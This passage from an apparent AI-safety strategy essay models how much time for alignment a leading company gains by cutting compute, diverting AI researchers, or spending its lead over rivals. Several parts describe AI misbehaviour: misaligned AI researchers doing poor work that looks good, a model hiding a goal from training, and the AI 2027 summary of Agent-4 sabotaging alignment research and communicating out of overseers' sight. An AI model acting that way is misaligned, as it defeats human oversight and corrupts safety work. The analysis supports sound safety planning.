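The model may overstate the delay because it assumes the company keeps dividing its compute in the old proportions. A real company could look for a better split between training, experiments and AI researchers, and any improvement would shorten the delay. It could also adopt ideas from rivals that hadn't cut their compute, which the single-company model leaves out.

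### Six times slower, in months

Converting the factor into months requires an assumption about how long takeoff would last at constant compute. The table uses two example durations.

| Takeoff at constant compute | N = 3.5 | N = 6 | N = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 7 months (5 gained) | 12 months (10 gained) | 16 months (14 gained) |
| 12 months | 42 months (30 gained) | 72 months (60 gained) | 96 months (84 gained) |

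At the central estimate, even a tenfold cut in compute gains less than a year if takeoff would have lasted two months, but five years if it would have lasted a year. That is a sixfold difference, while moving from one end of the interval for N to the other changes the gain less than threefold.

These figures assume that the company cuts compute at the start. A later cut slows only the remaining progress. In the ten-doublings example at r = 2, a cut that slows progress sixfold gains about 14 months if made on the first day, but only about nine weeks if made after software has doubled five times.

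The company also has to keep its other chips out of research for the whole period. If it returned them to research, progress would speed up by a similar factor. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this danger about a deal that pauses software while compute keeps growing.

### Stopping compute growth instead of cutting compute

A company could also keep the chips it has and stop adding more. The AI Futures Project modeled this case with inputs that, without a freeze, produce an Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. When compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 and takeoff lasted well over five years. When it stopped growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrived only a year later than without the freeze, but takeoff lasted about four years, roughly three times as long.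 The group thinks three times is probably a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design.

A freeze takes effect slowly, because the company starts with as many chips as it would have had anyway and falls behind only as time passes. The group estimates that by default, growth in experiment compute multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and growth in human labor multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.2. About 70% of the growth in effort therefore comes from compute. Without growth in compute, the pace of software progress falls toward 30% of what it would have been, but only over several years. A freeze late in a short takeoff has much less time to take effect, whereas a cut slows progress immediately.

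*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also models slower compute growth, but without AIs doing research. The time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The paper assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. Software then follows the same kind of law as in the takeoff models, and its long-run growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

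Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on two families of openly released language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same while the training compute varies. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, although the line flattened at the top. Adjusting for larger models that had too little training data raised the figure to 95%. They don't consider this decisive because it comes from only two model families.

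The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and compares it with a scenario in which compute keeps growing at its past rate.

- AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.
- If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening hints, AI that completes week-long tasks half the time is seven years late instead of two.

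Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow years. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If compute growth halves but staff growth doesn't, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

These delays can't be compared with the factor of 6. In the AI Futures Project's estimate, AI does much of the research, compute drops suddenly, and progress continues with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues describe a company whose compute keeps growing, but more slowly, and their assumptions rule out a takeoff driven by software alone. Without growth in compute, progress in their model would eventually fade out.

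Their dates also now look too late. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time of the horizon since 2024 at 89 days, while the forecast extrapolates a doubling every seven months. The method needs the horizon and compute to grow in a fixed ratio, and they no longer do unless compute growth accelerated to match. If it didn't, something other than compute, possibly AI labor or new training methods, has been adding to progress, and a compute slowdown would delay these milestones by less than they calculated.

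Compute growth may slow even without a deliberate slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step. Each step is also taking longer to prepare. If Epoch AI is right, part of the delay from a freeze would have happened anyway.

### How much compute past advances needed

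All of these estimates depend on how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms. If they need little, ε is small and cutting compute slows software progress much less. Past algorithmic advances provide some evidence of how much they need.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that the developers of the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main phase of training. For each one, Barnett estimated the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The requirements were often modest. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though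 some of these took a lot of hardware to test.

He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would limiting researchers to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

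This evidence is less damaging than it looks for a tenfold cut at a leading company. Barnett tested whether researchers could have developed an innovation at all, whereas a takeoff model requires an estimate of how fast a company finds the next one, which depends on how many ideas it can try. His figures come from published papers, so they omit failed experiments, which may use a large share of the compute, and often omit later full-scale tests. The study also excludes the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI and the techniques developers apply after pretraining.

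Compute requirements have also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among the innovations that used substantial computation. If that continued, the median such innovation in 2028 would use about $10^{24}$ operations and hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s. A large company would still have that much hardware after a tenfold cut, but it could try fewer ideas at once. Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, which would reduce the effect of a cap.

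Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known advances by whether they help at any scale of compute or mainly at large scale. They estimate that the transformer, whose benefit depends on scale, cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 20 to 50. Two advances that help at any scale, a way of encoding word order and a way of keeping the network's internal values stable, each cut it by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers conclude that progress would continue if compute froze, but that the largest gains have tended to need large amounts of compute.

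They also trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three scale-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain on the smaller model but only 1.8-fold on the larger. Two advances they classed as scale-dependent made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly unchanged. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the runs stopped well before training was complete. Still, the smaller gain on the larger model suggests that results from small models are a poor guide to results on large ones, even for advances that supposedly work at any scale.

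*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that compute matters. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency for language models at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. By removing known improvements from a small transformer, the researchers could account for less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Adding further advances from other studies still left the total below 100-fold. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements overlapped.

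The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older network to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves imply about 77 times less. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The 2023 figures are a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they also depend on an assumption about which balance developers used at the time.

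If they are right, software efficiency depends on the amount of compute. A company on a tenth of the training compute would get less from the same methods, so the calculation above would understate its slowdown. As a made-up example, suppose each tenfold increase in training compute makes existing methods about 1.6 times more effective. Adding this to the formula raises N from 5.6 to about 7 at ε = 0.5 and β = 1.

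Neither set of findings measures ε directly, because nobody has run the same research program twice with different amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project says it is an open question how much software progress would slow if developers could no longer run the largest experiments. The group says that if progress would slow only a little, regulators may need to limit total compute instead.

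## What does moving AI researchers from capabilities to alignment buy?

A company can also slow down without giving up any chips by moving AI researchers from capabilities to alignment. This slows capabilities research, which lengthens the controllable window, and adds labor to alignment research, which makes the window more useful. How much longer the window gets depends on whether capabilities research is limited by labor or by chips for experiments, and the evidence on that is thin.

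### What capabilities research loses

Under the law of motion, a company that keeps a share $s$ of its AI labor on capabilities slows progress by a factor of $s^{-e}$, where $e$ is the elasticity of software progress to AI labor (λα in Davidson and Houlden's model). Moving 90% of the labor to alignment leaves $s$ at 0.1, which slows progress by a factor of about 1.26 if $e$ is 0.1 and about 3.2 if $e$ is 0.5.

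The table repeats this illustration for other shares. The last column assumes a window that would otherwise last three months, which is roughly how long ten doublings of software take with Davidson and Houlden's median inputs.

| Elasticity to AI labor (e) | Slowdown, half moved | Slowdown, 90% moved | Slowdown, 99% moved | Months gained, 90% moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
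| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 6.5 |

Across Davidson and Houlden's range for e, which has a median of 0.3, moving 90% of AI labor to alignment would slow software progress by a factor of 1.4 to 4. Moving half would slow it little anywhere in that range, because the remaining researchers would get in each other's way less and still have all of the experiment compute.

These factors apply to software. Capability also depends on training, and the company goes on training at full speed with the algorithms it already has. Capability therefore grows at its old pace at first and slows only as software falls behind, whereas a compute cut has its largest effect on the first day. Repeating the compute-cut derivation with training compute unchanged gives a settled slowdown of

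$$N = s^{-e/(1+\beta)}$$

At Davidson and Houlden's medians, this lowers N, the slowdown from moving 90% of AI labor, from 2.0 to about 1.7. If the company also moves 90% of its experiment compute to alignment, N rises to about 3.0. If it moves 90% of its training compute too, the effect is the same as the tenfold compute cut, and N is about 4.8. So a company would gain more time by moving compute than by moving AI labor.

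### When more researchers stop helping

The calculation so far treats e as a constant, but e could change a lot as AI labor grows. Suppose a lab has ten researchers, who can each design and analyze ten experiments a month, and enough chips to run 100. If every idea needs its own experiment, ten more researchers add nothing, and researchers and chips are complements. But if twenty researchers could plan so carefully that 100 experiments taught them as much as 200 did before, labor could replace chips, and the two would be substitutes.

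Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's formula corresponds to a σ of exactly 1, which is why e stays constant in their model. The general formula, with equal weights on compute C and labor L, is

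$$R = \left[\tfrac12 C^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so with C fixed at 1, no amount of labor can raise research effort R above $2^{-1/\rho}$.

The next table applies this formula to a 90% diversion, first at today's balance of labor and compute, and then after AI has multiplied labor 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's starting scenario. It leaves out the penalty for duplicated work, and including it would make every slowdown smaller.

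| σ | Ceiling on research speed, relative to today | Slowdown at today's labor | Slowdown at 900 times the labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 4.1 | 1.25 |

At a σ of 0.71, a diversion that would slow research fourfold today would slow it by only a quarter once AI labor was abundant. Even moving 99% of that labor to alignment would only halve the pace. If chips are the limit, diverting AI researchers gains the least time when the company has the most of them.

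### Would compute stop a software explosion?

The argument over σ began with a different question, whether AI could accelerate its own software progress on fixed hardware. Epoch AI argued that if labor and compute are complements, the acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. It claimed that at that value the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

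Davidson quotes and replies to this passage in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that a σ of 0.7 caps software progress at about six times today's speed. The economic estimates of ρ he mentions range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps between about 2 and 100. He finds a cap below 10 implausible because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress tenfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the system, options that a washing machine factory mostly lacks.

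He also objects that the formula lets the scarcest input limit progress. AI could improve by several routes, and only one of them has to work without much compute. The manufacturing data cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. The data also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

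His objection about experiments is harder to settle. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with labor. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the company also uses those algorithms to make its largest models more capable. Davidson responds that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, since training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

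This response is weaker than it looks. The number of large experiments worldwide could shrink while each leading company kept running about as many as before, because its budget grew along with its training runs. Josephson's guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a key crux. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which favors the sceptics on this question.

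The sceptics' case also has a problem if σ refers to compute in general rather than to large experiments. Companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff. If compute and labor were strong complements, companies should by now have more chips than their researchers could use, yet they keep buying more.

Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, or equivalently that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He puts the chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10% to 40%. In the Forethought note, he argues that values in this range make little difference to an explosion until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. They matter sooner when researchers are diverted, since after 900-fold growth in labor his range already implies a slowdown of anywhere from 1.8 to 3.2.

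### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, so how each company changed its mix of the two shows how easily one replaces the other.

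The estimate of σ depends on how the compute input is defined. With raw compute, σ is about 2.6, so labor and chips are strong substitutes. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies raised their compute per employee more than proportionally. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.1. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if labor couldn't replace those experiments.

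In the formula above, with 900 times today's labor, a σ of 2.6 means that moving 90% of AI labor slows research about ninefold. A σ of zero means it doesn't slow research at all. The estimates therefore cover nearly the whole range of possible answers, and their quality doesn't help much in choosing between them:

- The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are guesses from job postings and salary websites.
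- Research compute is a third of training compute for every company in every year, because The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two may define training differently.
- When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.6 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1.

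The assumption of a fixed ratio between training and research compute weakens the estimate of zero most. The regression is meant to explain research compute, but it controls for training compute, which is assumed to be three times as large. Relative prices can then explain only changes in headcount, so the result is weak evidence on how much research depends on large experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in 2026.

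A cruder method avoids σ. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget. Salaries and other labor costs make up about 70% of research spending in general, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 0.7 for labor. But AI research uses far more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.33 for human labor.

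The effect of moving AI labor depends on the share of the budget that goes to running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. If it were a tenth, the elasticity would be about 0.1, and moving 90% of the labor would slow research by a factor of about 1.26. The share is probably rising fast, since OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in the part of its research compute that runs AI for coding.

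### When human researchers are the limit

Human labor may be a bottleneck as well as chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. It sets σ at 0.61, the value in GATE, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This σ measures substitution between research tasks, and therefore between AI labor and human labor. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't settle the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson.

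Still, his formula for research effort shows how a diversion would work if people were the scarce input. Suppose a company has 100 times as much AI labor as human research labor. If AI can do half of the research tasks, moving 90% of the AI labor to alignment cuts research effort by a factor of only about 1.3, because the tasks that need people are the main limit on research. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the same diversion cuts research effort by a factor of about six.

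This reverses the conclusion about timing. Diverting AI labor slows research less as that labor grows if experiments are the limit, but more as AI takes over human-only tasks if those tasks are the limit. Human-only tasks could limit research early in a takeoff and chips for experiments could limit it later, in which case a diversion would slow research most somewhere in the middle.

Tadepalli also estimates whether AI labor or human-only tasks are more likely to hold research back. He finds that each doubling of cumulative research input yields 1.07 doublings in how much research a given amount of compute can do on automated tasks, and 3.45 doublings in the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research. The first figure is lower in 80% of his simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labor would eventually matter more than the remaining human tasks. Research effort would then fall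 almost in proportion to the labor that a company moved to alignment. But Tadepalli assumes that experiments never run short, so this is close to the most that moving labor could slow a company.

### What alignment research gains

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5% of its AI labor on alignment and moves 90% of its other AI labor to alignment. Alignment then has about 18 times as much labor. Alignment research would be about 4.3 times as fast if the elasticity of alignment progress to labor is 0.5, but only about 1.3 times as fast if it is 0.1.

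Total alignment progress within the window depends on how fast the work goes and how long the window lasts. If both kinds of research have an elasticity of 0.5, the company makes about 13 times as much alignment progress before capability crosses the window. If both have an elasticity of 0.1, it makes about 1.7 times as much. If compute limits capabilities research but not alignment research, it makes about 5 times as much, and nearly all of that gain comes from faster work.

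That last case is best for a company worried about its rivals. With an elasticity of 0.1 in capabilities research, the company makes about as much progress in a year after the diversion as it would have made in nine and a half months without it. With an elasticity of 0.5, it makes less than four months' worth, so it loses more of its lead but gets more time for alignment.

Some alignment research consists of reading, arguing and checking proofs, which needs few chips. Other work involves training models with deliberate flaws and testing whether a method finds them, which needs many chips. If most alignment work is of the second kind, many of the AI researchers moved to it would be idle unless the company also moved compute for experiments.

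AI labor may also be less useful for alignment than for capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. Checking whether a training method has removed a hidden goal or only taught the model to conceal it is much harder. AI researchers that are themselves misaligned could exploit this by doing poor work that looks good. So 18 times the labor may produce much less than 18 times the useful work, even without a shortage of chips.

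### When alignment work improves capabilities

Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers concerned with alignment helped develop it, and companies then used it to turn language models into useful assistants.

A simple way to include this spillover is to count a fraction f of the diverted labor as if it were still working on capabilities. After a 90% diversion, the effective share left on capabilities is 0.1 + 0.9f. At an elasticity of 0.5, a spillover of 10% reduces the slowdown factor from 3.2 to 2.3, and a spillover of 25% reduces it to about 1.75, which cancels about two thirds of the time gained. At an elasticity of 0.1, the slowdown factor is only 1.26 without spillover, so spillover can cancel only a little time.

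Nobody has a good estimate of f, and it probably varies a lot among kinds of alignment work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into faster research. An alignment method that made a chatbot more polite to customers would earn money but wouldn't speed up a takeoff much, except by paying for more chips. A method that stopped AI researchers from faking results would make every AI researcher still working on capabilities more useful. The company would want that method anyway, because it can't trust AI to do alignment research without it. So the alignment work that matters most for a diversion may also have the largest spillover.

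The takeoff models don't include a recommended share to divert, and company commitments have been much smaller than 90%. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team the following May. Using the formula for a compute cut and Davidson and Houlden's medians, moving a fifth of a company's current research and development compute to alignment would slow progress by a factor of about 1.16, adding about two weeks to a three-month window. OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed stock of compute, so it would be a smaller share of the company's later compute. If compute grew threefold a year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 0.25% of the 2027 stock.

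To halve the pace of software progress by moving AI labor alone, a company would have to move 75% of that labor at an elasticity of 0.5, 90% at 0.3, and 99.9% at 0.1, which would effectively be a pause.

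## How many months can a leader gain before a rival catches up?

A company that spends a year on two months' worth of progress gains ten months for safety work, but its rivals continue at normal speed throughout that year. If the company started with a three-month lead, its nearest rival would catch up in the fourth month.

### What each month of slowdown costs

The calculation is simplest if we count progress in months at the leader's normal pace. A leader that goes N times slower for D months makes D/N months' worth of progress. Suppose the nearest rival is L months behind on the same path, so that it does whatever the leader would have done, L months later. In D months the rival makes D months' worth of progress, so the lead shrinks by

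$$D\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The rival draws level when this equals L, which happens after

$$D = \frac{L}{1-1/N}\ \text{months}$$

A leader that slows to half speed loses half a month of lead each month, so a three-month lead lasts six months. At one-sixth speed, it loses five sixths of a month each month, and the lead lasts 3.6 months.

| What the leader does | Slowdown factor (N) | How long a 3-month lead lasts | Progress the leader makes in that time, in months at normal pace |
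| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves 90% of its AI labor to alignment (Davidson and Houlden's medians) | 1.7 | 7.3 months | 4.3 |
| Runs at half speed | 2 | 6 months | 3 |
| Cuts compute tenfold (the AI Futures Project's estimate) | 6 | 3.6 months | 0.6 |
| Pauses completely | Infinite | 3 months | 0 |

The last two columns always differ by three months. A mild slowdown lasts longer than a severe one but gains the same amount of time, because the leader would have made more of that progress anyway. In practice, a tenfold cut would use up the lead slightly sooner than the table shows, because the slowdown is greater at first.

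### The most a window can stretch

Suppose the controllable window would last W months at normal speed. The rival enters it L months after the leader and also needs W months to cross it, so it reaches the far end L + W months after the leader entered. A leader that wants to get there first can therefore take at most L + W months. That stretches the window by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{L}{W}$$

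and the extra time is never more than L.

A company acting alone therefore can't get many of the gains from a compute cut. If a tenfold cut slows takeoff sixfold, the company would need a 10-month lead to keep the cut in place throughout a takeoff that would otherwise last two months, and a five-year lead for one that would otherwise last a year. With a three-month lead, it can make the two-month takeoff only 2.5 times as long, which takes a compute cut of about threefold. It can make the year-long takeoff a quarter longer, which takes a cut of about a quarter.

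### How much of the takeoff fits inside a lead

The ceiling of L months doesn't depend on r, the returns to research, but the amount of progress in those months does. In the ten-doublings example with r = 2, the leader crosses the whole window in 2.8 months, before a rival three months behind has entered it. Using the whole lead to slow down roughly doubles the leader's time in the window. With r = 0.7, the crossing takes 62 months, and the first three months cover only about two doublings. Using the whole lead then lengthens the crossing by 5%.

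The lead therefore limits only some slowdowns. Halving research input at r = 2 gains 1.2 months, less than half of a three-month lead. At r = 0.7 the same cut would gain 26 months if the company could sustain it, but the rival catches up after about ten months, when the leader has finished fewer than four of its ten doublings.

Being caught also erases a much larger advantage at r = 2 than at r = 0.7. Late in the crossing at r = 0.7, software improves so slowly that a three-month lead amounts to about 11% in efficiency, and it would be hard to tell which company was ahead. At r = 2, a company three months past automating AI research has software a thousand times as efficient as that of a company that has just automated it.

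Measuring the lead at the rival's current pace can also give the wrong answer, because that pace changes during a takeoff. Suppose a rival is just entering the window, two doublings behind, and improving its software by one doubling a month. At that pace it is two months behind. But if r = 2, it speeds up and covers the two doublings in 1.4 months, and if r = 0.7, it slows down and takes 2.7 months. A leader using this measure will therefore overestimate its lead when takeoff accelerates, which is when it has the least time to correct the mistake.

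### When rivals don't follow the leader's path

The ceiling of L months applies when the rival would cross the window as fast as the leader would have. If a rival with less compute would need $W_r$ months instead of $W$, the leader can gain up to $L + W_r - W$. For example, suppose takeoff would take the leader two months, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 6 times slower. The rival would then need 12 months to cross the window, so a leader with a three-month lead could gain 13 months instead of 3. A large compute advantage can therefore add more time than the lead itself.

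A rival that moves at half the leader's normal speed never catches a leader that slows to half speed. If the leader slows to one-sixth speed, a lead that would take this rival three months to cover lasts 4.5 months, compared with 3.6 months against a rival moving at the leader's normal speed.

Rivals can also speed up. If the rival doubled its pace on the day the leader paused, a three-month lead would last six weeks. A rival might speed up by raising money on the news of the pause, by merging with other companies, or by reaching the point where its own AI can take over its research. The leader's slowdown would not affect when the last of these happens.

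The effect of copying is harder to estimate. A rival that learns from the leader's published methods or former employees can close a gap faster than the leader opened it. A pause by the leader doesn't slow such a rival at first, because the rival can still copy everything up to the leader's present level. Once it draws level, it has to find new ideas itself and may slow down. So copying probably shortens the lead but also makes the rival less likely to race far ahead afterwards. A rival that steals the leader's best model removes most of the lead in one step, and the longer the leader holds that model back, the longer thieves have to try.

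The assumption can also fail in the leader's favor, if the leader gains compute from other companies. Under the formula used for a compute cut, with the same illustrative inputs (an ε of 0.5 and a β of 1), a company with 2.5 times as much compute makes progress about twice as fast, which would cancel the effect of running at half speed. If the compute came from the nearest rivals, they would also slow down or drop out of the race.

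A government could bring this about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a United States that puts all development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) into one project under its direct control. It suggests the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, as a possible legal basis. But that government might not want to slow down. The report also quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

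### How much lead the plans assume

Published plans for the takeoff differ widely in how much time they assume. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts them by the political will each requires. The last column of the table applies the 1 + L/W limit to a window that would otherwise last three months.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time available | Most a 3-month window could stretch |
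| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Depends on the agreement, not on a lead |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 13 times |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 4 times |
| D | Nobody; a small team does safety work inside a company with little interest in it | Almost none | Hardly at all |

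(Greenblatt's Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name.)

Even the longest lead in the Plan C range is too short to slow a two-month takeoff sixfold, which requires a ten-month lead. A company with a nine-month lead could stretch a three-month takeoff to twelve months, and one with a two-month lead could stretch it to five. Plan B's three-year lead allows a sixfold slowdown only if takeoff at normal speed would last about seven months or less, because the slowdown adds five times the takeoff's normal length.

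This arithmetic doesn't apply to Plan A, because the rivals slow down too. The AI Futures Project also hopes for roughly ten years from its own proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the group's researchers, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, under a slowdown that the United States and China could verify.

Greenblatt also estimates the risk of AI takeover under each plan, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which companies make almost no dedicated effort to prevent it. These are personal judgments, and we can't use them to work out how much an extra month reduces the risk, because the plans also differ in how much labor and compute goes into safety. He concludes that people working on the problem should focus mainly on Plans C and D, where the time available is months at best.

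A company may be unwilling to use its whole lead to slow down. *What's the short timeline plan?* asks what advice one could give a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. Such a company would delay by at most three months even if it had a nine-month lead.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of a leader using up its lead. It is fiction written as a forecast, about an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races and one in which it slows down. The intervals between events matter more here than the dates, which were forecast in April 2025. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, and in early 2026 it moved them earlier because coding agents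 had improved faster than it expected.

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Then Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and China pools its companies' researchers and chips under DeepCent. By August 2027 the gap is two months, so OpenBrain has lost about four months of its lead without slowing down. DeepCent still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. The compute formula, with the same illustrative inputs, puts DeepCent at about 1.7 times slower than OpenBrain, which is close to the scenario.

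In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. The evidence is circumstantial, and the team's opponents point out that a pause could give China the lead. After a leak to the press, a committee of executives and officials votes six to four, to slow down in one ending and to continue in the other. The endings don't differ in any other way at that point.

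| Month | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, later shuts it down and trains a weaker system, Safer-1 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 has built a successor, Agent-5; DeepCent is three months behind | The government moves rivals' compute to OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | DeepCent has drawn level |
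| January 2028 | | Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October |
| February 2028 | | OpenBrain is slightly ahead again |
| April 2028 | | Superintelligence |

OpenBrain slows down in stages. It first cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they have to message one another in English, which older AI systems can read. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times the alignment expertise it had. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older systems, including Agent-3. Its new model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read instead of the unreadable strings of numbers Agent-4 used.

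The lead arithmetic leaves out this kind of slowdown, in which OpenBrain goes backwards. The AI that OpenBrain was using in August made research 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Agent-4 made it 70 times as fast. Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. By that measure, switching to Safer-1 was enough to lose more than two months of progress, which was the whole lead. OpenBrain needs until January to get back to where it was in October, and this recovery accounts for three of the four months by which the slowdown delays superintelligence.

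OpenBrain gains four months by slowing down, more than its lead should have allowed. In October it is two months ahead of DeepCent and, in the race ending, two months from superintelligence. Without outside help, it could have stretched those two months to four before DeepCent caught up. In the slowdown ending it takes six and is still ahead, with DeepCent close behind. If DeepCent had stayed three months behind the race ending's path, as it was in November, it would have reached superintelligence around March 2028, a month before OpenBrain did.

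Extra compute and sabotage make up the difference. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February. Without the extra compute and sabotage, the leader would have been level with its rival in December and behind it in January, when the leader finally had an aligned model.

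### Which parts of the scenario come from a model

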